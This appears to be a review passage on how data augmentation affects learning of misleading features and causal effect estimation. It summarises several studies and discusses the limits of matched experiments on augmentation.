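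Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, used artificial data to vary which features an augmentation disturbs. Each example had five informative features caused by the outcome and five misleading features linked to it only in the training data. Adding noise to all five misleading features reduced the error to that of a model that used only the informative ones. Adding the same kind of noise to the informative features increased the error. Adding noise to both kinds still gave lower error than no augmentation, as long as the noise covered at least three misleading features.

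This is close to a matched comparison, because every disturbed feature received noise from the same distribution. But the features could differ in their own variance, and Ilse and colleagues didn't measure the size of the shift.

They also trained a network to tell coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label on 80% or 90% of training pictures but on only 10% of test pictures. Without augmentation, test accuracy was 17.1%, so the network had clearly learned to use colour. Random changes of hue and position raised it to 74.1%. The highest accuracy one could expect was 75%, because they had deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels.

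*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model with unlimited data and a hidden common cause of the inputs and outcomes. It proves that augmentation never worsens the estimate of the inputs' true effect if it leaves the outcome unaffected. Such augmentation improves the estimate only if it disturbs misleading features. In the experiments, the augmented dataset was the same size as the original, so dataset size can't explain the improvement. Stronger augmentation gave better estimates in the simulations, the opposite of what the minimal-shift account would suggest.

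Augmentation that preserves the label can still hurt accuracy on real images. Ilse and colleagues found that random rotations alone caused a drastic drop in accuracy on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A rotated dog is still a dog, but dogs are usually upright, and a network that ignores orientation loses that clue. Applying all the augmentations on their list at once gave 58.8% accuracy on this dataset, compared with 74.9% for a selection of colour changes. The rotation result is a counterexample to *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), which states that label-preserving augmentation won't hurt a network's accuracy on data from new sources.

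None of these studies measured whether the networks had become invariant and how much of the gain came from invariance. A mediation analysis tries to estimate that share. Suppose recolouring lowers a network's sensitivity to colour by 20 points and raises accuracy by 0.5 points. If each 10-point fall in sensitivity raises accuracy by 0.2 points when the training pictures stay the same, invariance accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 points. The estimate is valid only if nothing else affects both sensitivity and accuracy.

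*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) compared 150 models and found a correlation above 0.84 between accuracy and invariance to removing colour, with similar results for rotation. But larger models and more training data can improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

*Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) varied invariance directly by comparing ordinary augmented training with a version that also rewarded similar internal responses to altered copies of the same image. The added reward made the responses much more invariant in the deeper layers, but test accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 92.2%. Invariance inside a network therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how much accuracy improves, at least when the network already trains with augmentation.

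### Limits of a matched experiment

No experiment can match two different augmentations on every measure of shift, so a defender of the minimal-shift account could pick another measure after seeing the results. Naming the measures before training prevents this, but the conclusion then applies only to those measures.

An experiment also cannot produce a ranking of augmentations that holds for every task and model. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) tested individual operations on several datasets and found none that always gave a strong improvement. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets of computer-drawn shapes but hurt on three others, including a set of wild animal photos taken by automatic cameras. Changing the colours helped on most datasets but hurt on microscope images of tissue.
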